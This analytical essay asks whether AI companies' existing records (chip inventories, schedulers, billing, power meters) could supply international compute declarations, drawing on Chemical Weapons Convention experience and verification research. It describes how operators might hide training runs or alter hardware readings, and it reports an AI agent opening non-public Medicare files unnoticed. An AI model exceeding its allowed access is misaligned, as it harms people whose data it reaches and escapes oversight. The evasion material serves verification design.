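Frontier laboratories probably keep good records too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says they are likely to track their computing use "meticulously", because computing is expensive and a large training run takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. This is a reasonable inference about how companies behave, but it is not a survey of the records they keep.

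Records that a data centre already keeps for other purposes may not be usable for a declaration. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes a research data centre whose engineers wanted to know how much energy each part of it used. The data that such facilities typically collect were not enough to show this, so the engineers built a new system to measure computing, storage, networks and the building's power supply together. A declaration would require much less detail than they needed, and a hyperscaler may have better instruments than a research centre.

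### Why chemical reports could not be reused

American officials had hoped to save chemical companies work in a similar way, by taking the information for the Convention's declarations from reports that companies already filed with environmental, transport, trade and statistical agencies. Two studies found that those reports could not supply it, and BIS still cites both studies in the 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

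The earlier study, Anders (1992), *Domestic Reporting Requirements for Chemical Industry*, was for the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Defense Department. It reviewed the federal reporting rules one by one and found that no agency collected everything the treaty would require. The Environmental Protection Agency came closest, with a list of more than 60,000 chemicals, but it updated production figures only every four years, and the 1990 update left out three Schedule 3 chemicals. The International Trade Commission surveyed makers of organic chemicals every year, but its staff believed that only 80 to 90 per cent of them replied. Its figures showed 13 scheduled chemicals in production between 1988 and 1990, but Anders noted that no one could be certain these were the only ones. Nobody routinely collected the production capacity of individual plants.

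The law also limited data sharing. Agencies could usually share only totals and general studies, not individual companies' figures, and the Census Bureau could use its data only for statistics. OTA added in 1993 that no regulatory law allowed agencies to pass companies' data to an international organisation. Congress would have had to amend several laws before the OPCW could receive any of the existing reports.

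OTA's comparison with the Toxic Release Inventory, an annual report on pollution, shows that similar-looking forms can differ in their thresholds, contents and deadlines. A plant had to file an Inventory report for a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) a year. A plant that made 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor would have to declare it under the Convention but could leave it out of the Inventory, even if the chemical was on both lists. A plant that made 12 tonnes would file both reports, but its Inventory report would cover how much of the chemical had escaped or gone to waste, not how much the plant had made. The Inventory report was also due on 1 July, four months after the American deadline for chemical declarations.

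"Processing" could mean different things in the Convention and in American environmental law. The Convention's definition excludes turning one chemical into another, but OTA found that the American law drew no such clear line. A company that copied its processing figure from one form to the other could have made a false declaration.

These findings are weaker evidence against the telemetry argument than they may seem, because they mainly concern reports that companies had already sent to the government, whereas the telemetry argument is about companies' internal records. OTA was more optimistic about internal records. Large chemical companies already had computerised accounts that combined production, stocks and trade. They would have to modify the software to produce more detail sooner, but the largest companies expected no significant increase in staff or costs. One company with 50,000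 employees already had about 1,700 people spending most of their time on reports for regulators, so one more form made little difference.

### An AI declaration, item by item

No government has an agreed form for AI sites, but a plausible one would ask for six things.

| Item | Where the company keeps the data | Work left over |
|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | Leases and equipment contracts | Deciding which owner files |
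| Chip types and numbers | Asset inventory | Leaving out spare, broken and undelivered chips |
| Power capacity | Electrical plans and utility contract; meters record only the power drawn | Separating computing from cooling |
| Largest training runs | Job scheduler, and billing for rented chips | Grouping jobs into runs and estimating operations |
| Large customers | Billing | Linking accounts and resellers to the real user |
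| Planned expansion | Purchase orders and building plans | Deciding which plans are firm enough to report |

Only the training runs depend mainly on telemetry. The other items come from ordinary business records, which chemical companies also have. AI companies therefore have less of an advantage than one might expect from the amount of data they collect.

The chip count should be the easiest number to produce. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips has good reason to know where they are, and its inventory probably lists each one by model and serial number. Location and ownership rarely change, so once the company has settled who files, it could copy both from the last declaration.

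A company cannot read a site's power capacity off a meter, because a site built for 100 megawatts may draw only 60 in its first year. The form also has to specify whether capacity includes cooling and other overheads. Otherwise, if a building can draw 130 megawatts and 30 of them go to overheads, one company might report 130 and another 100. Once the definition is clear, a company can find either figure in minutes.

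Training runs need more judgement, because the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, may record one run as several jobs. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 50 days, and restarts it nine times after faults or changes of plan. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed for 8-bit operations, the run takes about 10^26 operations, just over the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. But the scheduler may list ten jobs of about 10^25 operations each. A search for jobs above the threshold would find none, so somebody who knows the project has to add them together.

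Laboratories may also sort the same work differently, and so report different totals, unless the form gives a rule. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies report computing under headings such as pre-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments and internal inference, and it identifies this sorting as the main difficulty. For example, a laboratory that uses one model to write text for training the next could count that work as inference or as part of training.

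For large customers, billing records are a good start. Heim and colleagues thought customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long. Customers could more easily give a false name or address. A customer might also use several subsidiaries or rent through a reseller, so the cloud company would have to find out which accounts belonged together. It may already know this for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips, because it negotiates with them directly.

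Telemetry doesn't record planned expansion. Somebody has to decide whether a site becomes "planned" when the company buys the land, signs a power contract or orders the chips. Chemical companies have the same difficulty with Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts. OTA warned that firms making small batches to order often could not predict the coming year and would have to amend their reports. The UDOC form requires no forecast, so it avoids this work. An AI form could also omit forecasts, but in a fast-growing industry a government may care more about next year's sites than this year's.

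### Designing the form around the records

The treaty's negotiators set its thresholds and definitions before most chemical companies had thought about how they would report. A government writing an AI declaration form can still look at AI companies' records before it sets its own.

The most useful step would be to ask companies for numbers they already have and leave any conversion to officials. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a different approach in China's national system, where operators report their operating, unfinished and planned equipment every quarter as a theoretical top speed in 32-bit operations. This gives the government one total that it can compare over time, but a company that planned its work in 8-bit operations would need a separate calculation for the form. If it could report "40,000 H100s" instead, officials could calculate any speed they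 wanted from the published specifications, using the same method for every company.

The Chinese system also shows that operators can regularly report their computing capacity, including equipment that does not exist yet. The paper gives no figure for operators' time, so it does not show that the reports take little work. The reports also don't cover customers or training runs, which take more work to report.

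*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires some data centres, those with special status under its export rules as "Data Center Validated End Users", to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These data centres could probably take the chip count for an AI declaration from the same logs. Other buyers of exported chips have no general duty to keep an inventory for BIS, although many presumably keep one for themselves.

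As the chemical studies suggest, governments that want to reuse these reports should settle the legal questions first. The office that handles AI declarations may not have access to a report that a company files under export law, and an international body is even less likely to have it. A law could allow the sharing from the start and set the same deadline and definition of a site for both reports. Otherwise companies would have to file twice, even if both forms drew on the same database.

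A form limited to existing records would leave out some of what governments most want to know. BIS's 2024 proposal also covered security measures and the results of safety tests. An engineer or lawyer has to write those answers, which can't be taken from scheduler or power meter data.

### The cost of extraction

Gathering records takes most of the time on a chemical declaration, so software that gathered them could save far more time than online filing has. An AI company's engineers would first have to build that software, which would mean connecting the inventory, scheduler and billing systems, agreeing on definitions with the lawyers, and testing the results against a declaration done by hand.

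The table below assumes that this takes 500 hours. It also assumes that each declaration takes 11.9 hours by hand, as in the earlier illustration, and three hours with the new software. Nobody has measured any of these times for an AI company.

| Company | Hours a year by hand | Hours a year with software | Time to recover the 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites, quarterly filing | 476 | 120 | About 17 months |
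| Ten sites, yearly filing | 119 | 30 | About 5½ years |
| One site, yearly filing | 11.9 | 3 | About 56 years |

Automation would be worthwhile for a hyperscaler that filed every quarter, but a company with one site would do better to fill in the form by hand. The saving also depends on the form staying the same. If the government changed its definitions every two years and engineers had to redo most of the work, a company with ten sites would lose time by automating a yearly declaration.

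The three hours are for a person to check the result. An inventory may still list chips that left the building last week, and a company that faces fines for a false declaration will have someone read the figure before sending it to the government.

Protecting customers' data could add to the cost. A scheduler's log may include user names, file names and the working title of an unreleased model. Heim and colleagues warn that even technical data about how a chip is running could reveal something about a customer's data. A cloud company that handed over raw logs would probably need legal advice and might break its contracts. It could avoid most of these problems by sending only totals, such as the number of chips and hours each large customer used. The totals are still confidential business information, because a rival could use them to learn how fast a laboratory is growing, but a lawyer can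 review them much faster than raw logs.

### Whether the government can rely on the records

The fourth claim is the weakest. A company's own records are good evidence if it has no reason to falsify them, or if somebody else would notice if it did. A customer that pays by the hour will complain about an inflated bill, and the cloud company will notice if the bill is too low. This check is weaker when one company owns both the chips and the laboratory, as Google does.

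Technical readings have a similar problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that chip-use counters, on-chip clocks and records of memory traffic come from hardware the operator controls. A company that wanted to hide a training run could try to change the readings before anyone else saw them.

Even if a company reports its readings honestly, they may not show what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also uses network and chip data does better, and has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests on ten types of model. But 95 per cent may not be enough if training is rare. If a data centre ran 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 were training, and the software was wrong about 5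 per cent of each kind, it would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged job, and half would be false alarms. A company could also alter its jobs to disguise them, although Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the jobs down.

Chip use also does not show what the computation is for. A cluster could train a model for designing medicines or one for designing poisons, and the power meter might record nearly the same curve. The OPCW has an advantage here because its inspectors can see a chemical plant's equipment and ask for a sample of its product.

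Inspectors could guard against false readings by using a meter that the company does not control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what such a meter could detect. Training makes power use rise and fall regularly, and the paper's method looks for rhythms between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A meter that averages its readings over more than about 0.6 seconds starts to lose part of that range. A utility meter that stores one average every 15 minutes would lose the rhythm completely, although it would still record the total energy. Inspectors may therefore need to install a new meter to check a declaration, even if the company's existing power records are adequate for making one.

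### What checking would cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a company's declared work is what the company says it is, and that the company has no undeclared work or hidden data centres. A company's logs help with the first task but cannot settle the second, because a company that hides a cluster will not send that cluster's logs.

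Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting for known data centres. The company keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors check it, and the company then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of top speed. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 80 million chip-hours, the remaining 28 million are too few for that run. But a run at full speed would need only 14 million, so the result depends on how efficiently a cheating company could use its chips. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this efficiency among the problems researchers still have to solve.

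Inspectors could check the register by repeating part of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust and comparing the results. If they repeated 1 per cent of a run of 35 million chip-hours, they would need 350,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 (2026) per chip-hour, that would cost $700,000, more than five times what 20 firms would spend in a year on the lightest declarations in the earlier illustration. The 1 per cent is also an assumption, and the estimate excludes the cost of building and guarding the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues give no total cost, and they caution that many of the technologies they describe have "yet to be built or stress-tested".

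Counting chips is much simpler. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. But labels can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, and that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, which takes longer than reading a label.

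Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk cases. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place could confirm the chip's rough location more cheaply. Audits of how much computing a cloud company has sold to each customer would use the billing and allocation records, but Avellar and Grunewald expect these audits to be only moderately effective. They do not price any of these methods. In the chemical system, BIS allows as much time for one inspection as for about 109 UDOC declarations, and even the lower costs that companies report imply that one inspection equals about 40 declarations. Even a large saving on declarations could therefore be small compared with the cost of an inspection.

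### Records that nobody reads

A company can also record something important without noticing it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Whatever OpenAI's systems had recorded at the time, the company did not learn of this until August.

A declaration of sites, chips and power would take little work, because the company only has to look up facts that it already uses to run its business. Asking about incidents as well would add much more work. To find unexpected behaviour, staff have to decide what would count as suspicious, search a very large volume of logs for it, and investigate what they find. The logs make this work possible but not cheap. If a quarterly form due in July 2026 had asked whether any agent had entered a system without permission,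 OpenAI would have had to leave out the Medicare case and correct its answer in August.
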